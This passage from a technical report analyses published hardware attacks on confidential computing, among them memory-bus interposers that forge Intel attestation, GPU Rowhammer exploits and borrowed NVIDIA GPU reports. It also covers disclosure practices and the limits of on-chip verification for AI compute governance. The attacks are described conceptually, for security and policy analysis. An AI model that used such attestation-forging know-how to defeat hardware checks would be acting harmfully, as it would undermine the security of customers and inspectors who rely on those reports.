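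The results for AMD were more limited. On a Zen 5 server, the team extracted signing keys from the encryption library OpenSSL running inside a confidential virtual machine, but did not report stealing the key that signs AMD's attestation reports. Sakurai (2026) notes in *TEE Anchor* that Intel's systems hold their attestation keys in main memory, where an interposer can observe them. AMD's keys are not safe in general, though, since Shen and Qin later extracted the secret behind them from an older AMD chip using software alone.

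Moving the attestation keys out of main memory would not protect the customer's data. Chuang and colleagues also attacked Secret Network, a blockchain that uses SGX to keep its programs' data private. They read a private key from the protected program and used it to obtain the network's master key, without forging any report.

TEE.fail came a few weeks after researchers disclosed two attacks on DDR4, the previous generation of server memory. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, also used a passive interposer to build a dictionary of encrypted values, and recovered an SGX attestation key. Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, used an active interposer that makes two memory addresses point to the same location. According to Intel (2025), this let the attacker read and write SGX-protected memory.

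Keysight (2025), a maker of test equipment, says the two teams' interposers cost between $50 and $1,000. The WireTap researchers, quoted by The Hacker News (2025), say their own attack mainly threatens confidentiality, while Battering RAM mainly threatens integrity.

Intel's newer server chips have an integrity mode that can detect altered memory, which offers some protection against Battering RAM. It should not stop TEE.fail, which only has to read memory. Because TEE.fail works on DDR5, it can also attack Intel's TDX and, through it, NVIDIA's confidential computing.

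### A borrowed GPU report

Chuang and colleagues used dstack, Phala's software for running applications in confidential virtual machines, to test what this meant for GPUs. They forged the Intel report and presented it with a genuine NVIDIA report from a different computer. They did not own a GPU themselves, according to a statement on their website quoted by Goodin. Two applications built on dstack, one for hosting programming notebooks and one for chatting with a language model, accepted the pair of reports and ran without any hardware protection.

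The substitution worked because NVIDIA's GPU report does not identify the virtual machine that presents it. Normally, genuine software in the virtual machine links the two, and the CPU's report shows that the software is genuine. Once the researchers could forge the CPU's report, they no longer needed genuine software and could use a GPU report from anywhere.

If a customer's data goes to a protected machine in a well-guarded data centre, reports forged elsewhere do not harm that customer. But the customer can no longer tell from the reports alone whether the data went there.

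### Whether NVIDIA's protection was broken

There is a reasonable case that NVIDIA was not at fault. Its keys stayed secret, its report accurately described a real GPU in the correct state, and nobody read data from inside a protected GPU. Intel's part failed, and Nertney and Mandakolathur state in NVIDIA's white paper that the CPU vendors' technology protects the data in host memory. On this view, NVIDIA is not to blame if a verifier accepts a genuine GPU report from a system it does not belong to.

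But the passport comparison also shows the weakness in this defence. A passport has a photograph that ties it to the person presenting it, and NVIDIA's report had nothing equivalent. NVIDIA designed the report and requires customers to use another vendor's CPU, so the connection between the CPU and the GPU is part of its product.

NVIDIA had also promised protection against this kind of device. Its white paper lists interposers on PCIe and DDR memory among the basic physical attacks that the mode should withstand. The Hopper GPUs use HBM, so "DDR" presumably refers to the host's memory, where the researchers put their interposer. The white paper does not define the "sophisticated" attacks it excludes, but the term can hardly cover a device that NVIDIA treats as basic. Goodin also quotes an NVIDIA claim to protect against "anyone with physical access to the servers".

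NVIDIA told Goodin that physical controls, in addition to trust controls such as Intel TDX, reduce the risk to GPUs. TEE.fail broke TDX, so protection now depends mostly on the physical controls.

TEE.fail broke the guarantee that customers were paying for, because they could receive valid evidence that their data was protected when it was not. It did not break the GPU's own isolation, and replacing NVIDIA's keys would not help.

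### The dispute over physical attacks

Intel and AMD responded that physical attacks of this kind are outside their threat models. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the new research does not change the company's position. For the DDR4 attacks, Intel had already declined to issue a CVE, the public identifier for a security flaw, and pointed to a 2021 paper on the limits of its memory encryption. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations.

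An Intel spokesman told Goodin that fully addressing such attacks would involve significant trade-offs in the cost of running the machines. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel has also indicated that a microcode update, its usual way of correcting a CPU's behaviour, cannot fix the memory encryption on existing chips.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to AMD's technology, argues that the attacks "confirm rather than refute" the decision to exclude physical access, because if cheap equipment can defeat memory encryption, the vendors were right not to promise protection against it. It also acknowledges that in most clouds one company both guards the hardware and runs the software that manages the virtual machines, so the customer has to trust the company to guard the hardware while distrusting the software it runs.

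The researchers answer that many people use these products to avoid trusting the operator. Some blockchain networks let any machine join if it presents a valid report, regardless of its location or owner. Daniel Genkin, one of the TEE.fail researchers, told Goodin that users have no way to verify whether a server is in a reputable facility or "an attacker's basement". HD Moore, a security researcher who was not on the team, was surprised that Intel and AMD exclude physical access "when it's the entire point".

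Intel and AMD correctly say they had published the exclusion. But customers can use it only if they can tell whether it applies to them, and a standard attestation report contains no evidence of where the machine is or who can open it. Goodin found more than a dozen organisations whose public descriptions of the protection were confusing, misleading or false, so even well-informed buyers seem to have missed the limit.

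The cost of equipment is also a poor long-term defence. In *Security issues in Protected PCIe mode*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one respondent concedes that a physical attacker could compromise the unencrypted NVLink traffic between Hopper GPUs, but adds that suitable analysers may be hard to obtain because NVLink is proprietary. People had said much the same about tapping server memory before a team did it with second-hand parts.

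### Binding the CPU and GPU reports

One defense against borrowed GPU reports is to tie the GPU's report to the CPU's. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that puts NVIDIA's report inside Intel's, so that one Intel signature covers both and nobody can swap the GPU report after the CPU has signed. This would not stop TEE.fail, because an attacker with a stolen Intel key could put any GPU report inside a forged Intel one.

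Engineers from Microsoft, Intel and NVIDIA are drafting a common format for the combined result of CPU and GPU checks. *EAT Attestation Result (EAR) profile for Intel® Trust Domain Extensions (TDX)* (Kostal, Yeluri and colleagues, 2026) includes a field that records whether all the components are provably bound to each other, as "true", "false" or "unknown". This is the right thing to record, but the field is optional, and a "true" is only as reliable as the method the verifier used to reach it. The draft also assumes that GPUs do not share confidential data over NVLink, which rules out many large models.

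Trusted I/O, the planned direct link described earlier, would tie the GPU to the virtual machine in hardware. The July 2026 version of the draft already mentions GPU reports for this mode.

If the CPU has not been compromised, trusted I/O should make it much harder to substitute another GPU. But it would not protect the memory bus, and the customer would still learn about the link from the CPU's report. An attacker who can forge that report could describe a link that does not exist. To rule this out, the GPU would also have to sign a statement identifying the CPU at the other end of the link, and the customer would need a way to check that the CPU's own keys were still safe.

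### Proving who holds the machine

In the meantime, software can make repeated values rarer. Chuang and colleagues suggest storing a changing 64-bit counter next to every 64 bits of sensitive data, so that no encrypted block repeats. This would double the memory the data uses, and programmers would have to build it into each application.

Most of the other defences try to verify who controls the hardware. Rezabek and colleagues combine the CPU's report with evidence from a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security component whose certificate comes from the cloud company. The customer can then check that the virtual machine is running on that company's hardware. The researchers assume a cloud company would not attack its own servers, because the damage to its reputation would outweigh any gain.

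Sakurai proposes a simpler method in which an organisation signs a certificate for the unique identifier of each CPU it owns, and customers compare this identifier with the one in the CPU's report. Keys stolen from another machine do not help the attacker, because the vendor's certificate ties them to that machine's identifier. The check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests, compared with the 300 to 550 milliseconds that Rezabek and colleagues reported for obtaining evidence from a TPM.

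Intel has a similar scheme called Platform Ownership Endorsements, but only for its own CPUs. The engineer at Ritual wrote that the tools for it had not yet been released. But in September 2026, Sakurai described it as part of Intel's attestation software.

These certificates cover CPUs but not GPUs. That may be enough, because honest software on a trusted CPU can check the GPU. A cruder approach is to restrict who can join a network. According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that published a response to the attacks either already did this or began to.

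All these schemes rely on the owner to keep attackers away from the machine. Sakurai excludes attackers who can reach the organisation's own hardware, and Goodin points out that a government could order a cloud company to carry out the attack. A large cloud company's certificate would still be useful to the hospital in the earlier example, which mainly needs to know that its records are not on a stranger's machine, but it would be of little use to an inspector checking the owner.

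## How closed documentation and disclosure terms limit the research

Before university groups could attack these chips, they had to work out facts that NVIDIA already knew, such as which addresses share a bank of memory. Missing specifications, firmware they could not read, legal terms, and a lack of test equipment and hardware access all slowed them down. Removing one of these limits would not remove the others. If NVIDIA published all its firmware, for example, a university would still have no equipment for testing HBM3 memory.

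### Missing specifications

NVIDIA does not publish the error-correcting code that its GDDR6 cards use, so Lin and colleagues had to deduce it from the errors that GPUThor caused. The cards also do not report which bits they have repaired. To find out which bits had flipped, the researchers changed one stored bit so that it could not flip the same way again, then repeated the attack. If the error did not come back, that bit was one of those that had flipped.

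Finding the uncorrectable errors took about a day for each bank and data pattern, or a day and a half if the researchers also identified the bits. They searched four of the A6000's 384 banks. Searching the whole card with a single pattern would take over a year, even without identifying the bits. If NVIDIA had published the error-correcting code (ECC), they could have collected flips quickly with ECC off and calculated which combinations would get past it.

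NVIDIA's public descriptions of its confidential computing mode are mostly overviews for customers. Gu and colleagues found that some of the control processors they needed to understand appear only in diagrams. NVIDIA's patents give more detail, but they use broad language to cover many possible designs, so they don't show which one the company built.

Better documentation would not have removed every obstacle. Gu and colleagues list complexity as a separate one, because NVIDIA added the new protections on top of older components. Data reach the GPU by several routes, each with its own format, and a tester has to study each route separately.

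### Unreadable firmware

Firmware determines what a chip actually does, which may differ from what its specification describes. Gu and colleagues could record the open driver's messages to the GPU but could not see how the control processors handled them, so they could not determine which processor produces the attestation reports.

Outsiders can find and trace bugs much more easily in code they can read. Bastide (2025), of the security company Quarkslab, described two bugs in NVIDIA's open Linux driver that let an ordinary program read and write the operating system's memory. Quarkslab traced one bug to a function in the published source code. If a task crashes at the wrong moment, Linux frees the task's memory, but the driver keeps a pointer to it and later uses that pointer. The closed firmware may contain similar mistakes, but they would be much harder for outsiders to find.

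### Missing test equipment

Researchers who study ordinary computer memory can plug a module into a test board and send it commands directly. They can also record its signals with a logic analyser. In *GPUHammer*, Lin and colleagues wrote that no open-source equipment of this kind existed for GDDR6 or for HBM newer than HBM2.

The lack of equipment matters most when an attack fails. The Zürich group's test board let it probe an HBM2 chip's hidden defence directly. The Toronto group had to infer the timing of the GDDR6 defence from bit flips. It found no bit flips on an A100, so it could not use the same method there.

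NVIDIA is only partly responsible for this. The companies that make the memory chips also keep their defences secret.

### No access to the hardware

The Toronto group could test GPUThor against ECC only on its own A6000, because the provider of its three rented cards did not let customers turn ECC on.

The rented A5000, the most vulnerable of the four cards, would have been a better test. Lin and colleagues estimate that it would suffer an uncorrectable error every 20 minutes with ECC enabled, about three times as often as the A6000, but they could not check this. The Next Web's *GPUThor breaks the error correction Nvidia recommended against Rowhammer* (2026) did not distinguish tested results from estimates and reported that the attack gains root access on all four cards with ECC enabled.

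Researchers who own the hardware still cannot always test its features. Gu and colleagues had eight H100s but could not run confidential computing across several of them, and trusted I/O was not available either, so they could discuss both features only in theory. Universities can rent but not buy chips such as Amazon's Trainium, so their researchers cannot get even this level of access.

### Licences and copyright

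Reverse engineering means studying a product to learn how it works. NVIDIA's driver licence forbids users to reverse engineer, decompile or disassemble software that the company supplies only as machine code. It also forbids translating firmware into another language, which could include turning it back into readable code.

NVIDIA's licence for GeForce software, which runs its gaming cards, similarly bans reverse engineering. It also bans use in data centres, except for blockchain processing. A university might therefore need NVIDIA's permission to test hundreds of cheap gaming cards in its own data centre.

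Most methods in this field avoid these bans. A researcher who measures memory response times is studying hardware and does not have to decompile anything. The open driver comes with its source code. Gu and colleagues came closer to breaking the bans when they recorded the closed CUDA driver's calls to a public encryption library, but they observed the driver from outside and did not decompile it.

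NVIDIA is not known to have used these clauses against a university. The clauses could still discourage some research, especially on firmware, but this effect would be hard to measure because researchers don't usually publish papers about studies they decided not to start.

Separately, Section 1201 of US copyright law bans breaking technical locks on copyrighted works, such as encryption on firmware. An exemption for good-faith security research, which the Librarian of Congress renewed for three years in October 2024, lets researchers break such a lock on a device they have lawfully acquired. But it doesn't cancel a licence they have accepted, so they could still be sued for breach of contract.

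### How coordinated disclosure has worked

In coordinated disclosure, researchers report a flaw to the vendor privately and delay publication until an agreed date. The delay, or embargo, gives the vendor time to prepare a fix before attackers learn of it. Quarkslab calls 90 days the standard period.

| Flaw | Reported to NVIDIA | Embargo | Vendor action | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPUHammer | 15 January 2025 | To 12 August 2025 | NVIDIA notice, 9 July 2025 | Paper in July 2025, code after the embargo |
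| Quarkslab's driver bugs | 18 June 2025 | NVIDIA asked for mid-January 2026; Quarkslab refused | No notice found | 14 October 2025 |
| GPUBreach | 11 November 2025 | No date given | NVIDIA said it might update its notice; Google paid $600 | By 6 April 2026 |
| GPUThor | 29 April 2026 | To 25 August 2026 | NVIDIA notice, 21 August 2026 | Paper on 25 August, code due on 15 November |
| Weaknesses in confidential computing | No date given | No date given | No public reply found | 2025 and 2026 |

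NVIDIA published the first notice about six months after the Toronto group's report. The notice's date comes from an article in The Register, quoted in IUCC's *Nvidia warns its GPUs*. The GPUHammer paper appeared in the same month as the notice, before the embargo ended, so by then the embargo seems to have covered only the code.

The GPUThor embargo lasted 118 days. According to CyberInsider (2026), the researchers kept their work private until NVIDIA had published its new guidance. They then planned to hold back the code for another 12 weeks, which would give administrators time to act on the guidance before anyone could download a working attack.

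NVIDIA did less in public about GPUBreach. Lin and colleagues helped reproduce the problem and explore ways to limit it, but the company told them only that it might update its existing notice. BleepingComputer's *New GPUBreach attack enables system takeover via GPU rowhammer* also reports NVIDIA's reply and the Google payment. OSG (2026), a consortium that pools computers for US scientists, warned its members about the attack on 6 April, about five months after NVIDIA received the report.

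*A kernel stack use-after-free*, a forum post by mustache_kimono, quotes Quarkslab's record of its dispute with NVIDIA over when to disclose. NVIDIA asked twice for a delay until mid-January 2026, about seven months after the report. Quarkslab saw no reason for the delay and set a deadline of 23 September 2025. It offered another 30 days if NVIDIA gave it more information, including the full range of affected products. Quarkslab published on 14 October, within those 30 days.

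### NVIDIA's terms for people who report flaws

NVIDIA runs a disclosure programme on Intigriti, a website that handles vulnerability reports for companies. Participants must keep their findings confidential and need NVIDIA's written permission to publish them. They must also respect any embargo, and the terms don't limit how long an embargo can last. If Quarkslab had accepted these terms, it would have needed permission to publish in October.

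In return, NVIDIA states that it does not consider testing within the programme's rules to be unauthorised, which could help a researcher who fears a legal claim. It also promises to credit researchers and reports that it first responds within five days on average.

The programme excludes attacks that require physical access to a victim's computer or interception of a connection. Yet in its white paper on confidential computing, NVIDIA promises protection against devices that record PCIe or memory traffic. Read literally, these exclusions rule out a report that this protection had failed. Most of the programme's exclusions concern websites and apps, so NVIDIA probably did not write them with confidential computing in mind. It may accept such reports anyway, but researchers have no written assurance that it will.

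These terms bind only people who take part, so researchers can still report a flaw and set their own deadline, as Quarkslab did. The Toronto group reported GPUBreach to NVIDIA's product security team, and nothing in its papers suggests that it accepted the Intigriti rules.

NVIDIA's disclosure programme pays researchers nothing. A separate programme pays between $150 and $15,000, but it covers only the CUDA Toolkit and the Container Toolkit, which gives programs in containers access to a GPU. Researchers who report flaws in the chip's memory, its firmware or the kernel-mode driver therefore receive no payment from either programme.

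Google paid $600 for GPUBreach, far less than the price of the card the group attacked. Payments this small cannot fund research that takes several people many months, so the work depends mainly on grants and salaries.

### Who pays for the research

A joint grant from Canada's research council for science and engineering (NSERC) and its signals-intelligence agency, the Communications Security Establishment (CSE), helped pay for all three Toronto studies: GPUHammer, GPUBreach and GPUThor. University of Toronto Mississauga's *U of T researchers discover graphics card vulnerability* (2026) lists NSERC, the CSE and the Canada Research Chairs programme as the funders of GPUBreach.

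As an intelligence agency, the CSE could exploit a flaw that nobody else knew about, but it also protects Canadian government systems, so it has reasons to want flaws fixed. The papers carry a disclaimer that their findings do not represent the agency's views. This cannot prove independence, but the group reported every attack to NVIDIA and published it. There is no public evidence that the CSE influenced the results or learned of them early.

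The acknowledgements in the three papers mention no money, internships or donated hardware from NVIDIA, though the GPUHammer team thanks the company and the cloud providers for responding promptly. However, Gururaj Saileshwar, senior author on all three papers, wrote an earlier paper with Aamer Jaleel and Stephen Keckler, who work at NVIDIA, on a Rowhammer defence called PrIDE, published in 2024.

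Joint papers can help outsiders learn how a company thinks about its hardware, but they can also make researchers reluctant to offend a partner. The Toronto group's later work shows no sign of this reluctance, since GPUThor found NVIDIA's recommended defence insufficient.

Internships could restrict students more directly. NVIDIA's disclosure programme is closed to anyone who has worked for or contracted with the company in the previous six months. A student who found a flaw soon after an internship there would probably have to report it another way, and might also have signed a confidentiality agreement.

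Researchers at IBM and Ohio State University wrote the main outside study of NVIDIA's confidential computing. IBM rents out NVIDIA GPUs in its cloud, so it benefits if customers trust the technology, but it also needs to know about any weaknesses. The study criticises NVIDIA's design in several places, and nothing in it suggests that IBM softened the findings.

### The argument for secrecy

NVIDIA has good reasons to keep some details private. A competitor could learn from the design of its memory controllers or firmware. Publishing a flaw also helps attackers, and NVIDIA asks researchers to let it fix problems before they publish so that it can protect its customers.

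The trade-secret argument is stronger for firmware than for the facts Rowhammer researchers needed. A map of which addresses share a memory bank reveals little about how to build a fast GPU, and a competitor could make one the way the Toronto group did, by measuring delays for about four hours per bank. Firmware source code might show how NVIDIA gets more speed out of its hardware, though even the full code would reveal much less than the chip's design would.

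There is better evidence that publication helps attackers. GPUBreach and GPUThor reused code that the Toronto group released with earlier attacks, and the GDDRHammer team ran GPUHammer's code on its own card. Attackers could have done the same. But the GDDRHammer team's test also confirmed that GPUHammer worked outside the laboratory that invented it, which gave users a stronger reason to act.

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only until someone else finds it. Three groups used GPU bit flips to take control of a machine at about the same time, and two researchers independently found the voltage attack on NVIDIA's GA100 chip. A government agency or criminal group might also find such flaws, and would have no reason to tell the vendor.

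The case for an embargo depends on what the vendor can do with the time. NVIDIA could correct Quarkslab's driver bugs with an update, so a delay could have given users a fix. No update can repair the memory in cards already sold, but during the GPUThor embargo NVIDIA could prepare advice, and the cloud companies the researchers had warned could change their settings. Those are good reasons to wait a few months, but not to let the vendor block publication permanently.

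### Delay, and what it did for defenders

Secrecy probably delayed the strongest of these attacks, though it did not prevent them. Since 2022, attacks on CPU memory had opened the aggressor row more often than the decoy rows. According to Lin and colleagues, GeForge and GDDRHammer both tried this on GPUs with little success. GPUThor succeeded only after the Toronto group worked out how the hardware merges memory requests.

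It is hard to tell how much of the delay in Rowhammer attacks on GPU memory came from secrecy and how much from other causes. Reading GPU memory is slow, and few researchers had tried to hammer it before 2025. Memory makers also keep the defences in CPU memory secret, yet researchers broke those years earlier.

During the delay, the published attacks made GPU memory look safer than it was. In July 2025, NVIDIA called Rowhammer an "industry-wide DRAM issue" in its *Security Notice* (2025). The company advised customers to turn on ECC, according to TechRepublic's *NVIDIA Issues Advisory After Demo of First Rowhammer Attack on GPUs* (2025). That was good advice against GPUHammer, but GPUHammer flipped so few bits partly because outsiders didn't yet know enough about the hardware.

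ECC still protected users who followed the advice from the attacks known at the time. But researchers had defeated ECC in CPU memory in 2019, and the GPUBreach paper warned that attackers might do the same on GPUs. A customer who read only NVIDIA's notice would have had less reason to prepare for such attacks.

NVIDIA changed its advice in August 2026, almost four months after it learned of GPUThor. OSG (2026) summarises the new notice for its members, who should combine ECC with the IOMMU, watch for memory errors and unexpected resets, and review how users share GPUs. Neither ECC alone nor a driver update is a complete defence. Google, Microsoft and Amazon had received private warnings about GPUThor, but smaller clouds and universities had to wait for the notice.

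Even with NVIDIA's new notice, OSG's members could not easily tell whether some of their cards were vulnerable. Their shared pool had included A10 and RTX 2080 Ti cards, both with GDDR6 memory. The notice did not list either as vulnerable, but that does not mean they are safe. NVIDIA warns that the risk depends on the memory device, platform, design and settings. An administrator can check the settings, but usually cannot find out how the memory's defences work.

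Researchers also withhold information to protect users. Lin and colleagues did not name the two cloud providers that left ECC off by default, to avoid exposing the providers' customers to attack. Those customers would have to check the setting themselves, and may not know they need to.

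## What the attacks imply for verification on AI chips

Several proposals for checking compliance with an AI law or treaty would use on-chip verification, which treats a chip's own reports or limits as evidence that its owner is following a rule, such as a ban on undeclared training runs above a certain size. The chips belong to the party being inspected, so inspectors who distrust them can't switch to other chips the way a cloud customer can switch providers.

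### Reports, location checks and licences

*What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) described how chips could help reveal a large undeclared training run. Each chip would periodically record a hash of the weights it was working on, and the owner would keep records of every training run. Inspectors would later pick chips at random, read the hashes and ask for the training records that explain them. They could rerun parts of the training on a computer they trusted to check that the recorded training produces those weights. If the owner had hidden a run, its hashes would have no matching records.

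NVIDIA's chips do not currently report which programs they run. The attestation report described earlier covers the GPU's identity, firmware and settings. Reporting programs as well would require new firmware, and inspectors would have to trust that firmware to record every run.

A location check only has to show that a chip is within a certain distance of a server. The server sends the chip a message and measures how long the signed reply takes. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives after 0.8 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 240 kilometres there and back, and the chip is within 120 kilometres of the server. In optical fibre, where light is about a third slower, the limit is 80 kilometres (50 miles). An owner can make a chip seem further away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem closer.

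A location check locates the key that signed the reply. If the owner has copied the chip's key to an ordinary computer in an approved country, that computer can answer the check while the chip runs somewhere else.

Licences go further, because the chip has to enforce them. In *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms* (2024), Kulp, Gonzales and colleagues at RAND, a US research organisation, described chips that stop working properly unless the owner regularly obtains a new signed licence. They also described chips that exchange data at high speed only within a fixed group, so that a buyer could not combine many small purchases into one large cluster. In *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a report for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Aarne, Fist and Withers argued that leading AI chips already had many of the features such schemes need, but thought the chips would need much better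 protection against owners determined to defeat them.

Two later proposals try to address that weakness. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a separate processor that checks how the accelerator is used, and putting both inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. Outsiders could audit the added processor's design, and the parties to an agreement could update its rules. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats the chip's own security as only one of six layers of verification. Its authors acknowledge that many of the technologies they describe have not yet been built or stress-tested.

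### Where the proposals stood in December 2026

Congress has been considering a much narrower use of these ideas, to catch smugglers. Eight lawmakers from both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in the House in May 2025, according to Reuters' *U.S. lawmakers introduce bill to address AI chip smuggling* (2025). The bill would require makers of advanced AI chips to provide a way to verify the location of chips they export.

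The bill does not necessarily require anything on the chip. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the version that a House committee passed in March 2026, which accepts software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms, including periodic on-site audits. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have up to a year after the law takes effect to impose the requirement, and then only "to the maximum extent practicable". The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, a campaign group that supports the bill, points out that the text does not require a kill switch or any feature that disables a chip outside an approved area.

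In July 2026, lawmakers began trying to add the Chip Security Act and two other export-control measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected that the curbs threatened global supply chains (Chow 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed, agreed on 3 December to include them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the final text could appear within days. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century, so some form of the Chip Security Act will probably become law.

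In May 2025, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told reporters there was "no evidence" of smuggling to China, according to The Wire China's *To Track or Not to Track*. But on 3 December 2026 he told senators that he believed it was happening, Mollman (2026) reported in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*.

NVIDIA has also moved towards location checks. In December 2025 it announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can show data-centre operators where their GPUs are. Using it was optional, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. A year later, NVIDIA said it would require non-US "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI chips, to use the tool to verify the identity and location of their chips for Commerce Department audits, according to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas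 AI chips* (2026).

NVIDIA has not publicly endorsed the bill's requirements. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which it belongs, called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. But Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former chip designer who cosponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that NVIDIA's representatives had privately said the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview. Foster had nothing in writing, and NVIDIA did not confirm his account.

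The disagreement over licences is sharper. Foster had earlier told Reuters that he wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from booting, and he now plans a bill in 2027 that would require a licence to operate an advanced GPU. Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025) quotes NVIDIA as saying that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them. The security research gives this objection some support, since a licence check adds firmware that can disable the chip, and that firmware could have mistakes like any other. The objection applies much less to signed reports and location checks, which do not have to disable anything.

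### The argument against relying on the chip alone

The attacks in earlier sections support an argument with five premises:

1. With on-chip verification, the inspector relies on a report or limit that comes from the chip.
2. The report or limit is only as reliable as the chip's keys, firmware and measurements.
3. The chip's owner may be a state with physical possession, time and money, and vendors' threat models largely exclude such an attacker.
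4. Small teams have already broken several parts of this system.
5. Outsiders cannot inspect much of the rest.

If all five premises are true, inspectors cannot safely rely on today's chips alone. Chips may still be able to support verification in the future, and their reports may still have some value now. There is a serious objection to each premise.

### Evidence from outside the chip

Few serious proposals would have inspectors rely only on the chip. Of the six layers in the scheme Baker and colleagues describe, two are separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three depend on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. Inspectors could also count machines, seal them and measure how much electricity a building uses.

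Tamper-evident seals would make some of the known attacks much harder. TEE.fail requires a circuit board between a server's memory and its slot, so an intact seal on the server would be good evidence that nobody had used the attack there since inspectors applied the seal. A seal would not help against Shen and Qin's attack, which extracted the root secret of an AMD processor without opening the machine.

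A network-monitoring device on the cables between chips could detect a large training run even if every chip's report was false, because chips that train a large model together have to exchange a great deal of data. The device might not need to read that data, since even encrypted traffic has a volume and timing, which several of the side channels described earlier exploit. Almusaddar and colleagues have used side-channel signals to detect when a GPU program departs from its expected behaviour, but their method assumes that nobody can tamper with the chip's performance counters, and an inspector could not assume that the chip's owner is unable to do so.

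Extra layers of verification help most if they fail for different reasons. Suppose the chips' reports and a network monitor would each miss a hidden training run 20% of the time. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss it only 4% of the time, but if the same attack defeats both, they will still miss it 20% of the time. A monitor that comes from the chips' vendor and uses the same control processors and keys might therefore add very little.

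This objection succeeds against the claim that the attacks rule out verification altogether, but it doesn't affect the argument about verification that relies on chips alone. The people who designed the layered schemes would mostly agree with that argument.

### Who else could sign a report

The second premise is nearly true by definition, since a signature cannot be more reliable than the key behind it. Critics can only object that an imperfect report can still be useful, just as banks keep issuing cards although criminals clone some of them. But a bank can absorb the loss from a cloned card, while a treaty might exist to prevent even one dangerous training run.

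The premise also implies that NVIDIA, as well as the owner, might forge a report, because NVIDIA supplies each GPU's identity key, certificates and reference values. In an agreement between the United States and China, a company under US law would hold the root of trust for both sides' NVIDIA chips.

*Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* raises a similar worry about CPUs. Its author thinks Intel and AMD almost certainly keep the root key material for every CPU they ship, and that a government could order them to hand over individual machines' keys. The author calls this speculative, though the US government issued more than 11,000 national security letters in 2023, which demand records from a company and forbid it to tell the customer. Nobody outside the companies seems to know what key material they keep, and China would have good reason to ask before it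 accepted attestation reports as evidence about American data centres.

Two rival states could each install their own key in every chip and accept only reports that carry both signatures, so that neither state could forge a report alone. But an owner who could extract both keys from the same chip could still forge its reports.

### When the owner is a state

Vendors largely exclude this attacker from their threat models. NVIDIA's threat model for confidential computing leaves out sophisticated physical attacks, and Intel and AMD exclude even fairly cheap physical attacks that tap a server's memory. Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud. This advice is useless to an inspector, since inspections exist because the two sides do not trust each other.

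NVIDIA's H100 also has a government security certificate. Corsec's *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU* reports that the chip passed FIPS 140-3, the US standard for hardware and software that handle cryptographic keys, at Level 2 of four. Level 2 mainly requires that physical tampering leave visible evidence. Only higher levels require active responses, such as erasing secrets when someone opens the case. The certificate is a reason to think that NVIDIA implemented its cryptography competently, but it isn't meant to show that the chip could resist a state's laboratory.

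The best objection is that a state would struggle to cheat secretly on a large scale. According to the same review of CPU attestation, an attack with a memory interposer is "loud", because someone has to obtain the equipment, get past the guards, install it on a working machine and collect the results. Several people would know, and any of them might talk. Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. Under a treaty, though, the guards would work for the party under inspection, so they would no longer keep the attacker out. They might still talk to inspectors, which is why the layered schemes include whistleblower programmes.

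The number of people a state needs also depends on the attack. Kate's voltage fault, which lifted factory limits on an NVIDIA GA100 card, took 1 to 48 hours per chip. If each chip took a day, 100 sets of equipment could process 10,000 chips in 100 days. An inspector might notice the staff, deliveries and modified boards of an operation that size, which would amount to a small factory. A flaw that software can exploit would require far fewer people and leave much less for an inspector to find.

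A state is the hardest adversary, but the Chip Security Act is aimed first at resellers and shell companies, which may have neither a laboratory nor much time. A location check could catch many of them even if a determined government could defeat it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund stresses that the chip's owner would control the checking software, so it would not be a backdoor. That may reassure an honest buyer, but it also lets a dishonest one stop answering the checks. The authorities would then know that something might be wrong with that chip, but not where it was, and without a kill switch it would keep working.

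### Which attacks matter for verification

Of the attacks in this report, Rowhammer gets the most attention but is the weakest evidence about verification on AI chips. The successful GPU attacks were on workstation and consumer cards with GDDR6 memory, and nobody has publicly flipped bits on a working GPU with HBM. Even if someone did, ruining a model or reading another tenant's data would not falsify the chip's report to an inspector. Rowhammer would matter to an inspector if the chip's owner could use it to change the firmware, some of which is held in GPU memory. This is conceivable, but no published attack has done it.

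The argument is almost as strong without Rowhammer. Researchers have forged Intel's attestation reports and passed off a GPU report from another computer as their own. They have extracted the secrets that AMD's reports depend on, once with voltage faults and once with software. One person working alone has removed factory limits on an NVIDIA data-centre chip. This attack is the most relevant to licences because a licence check is also a limit that the manufacturer builds in and the owner would like to remove.

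On-chip verification would rely most on the GPU's identity key, and the main gap in the published attacks is that nobody has published one extracted from an NVIDIA Hopper or Blackwell GPU. However, TEE.fail did not need NVIDIA's key to get a false result accepted. An inspector needs to know that the declared work ran on the declared chip, but the GPU's key proves only which chip signed the report.

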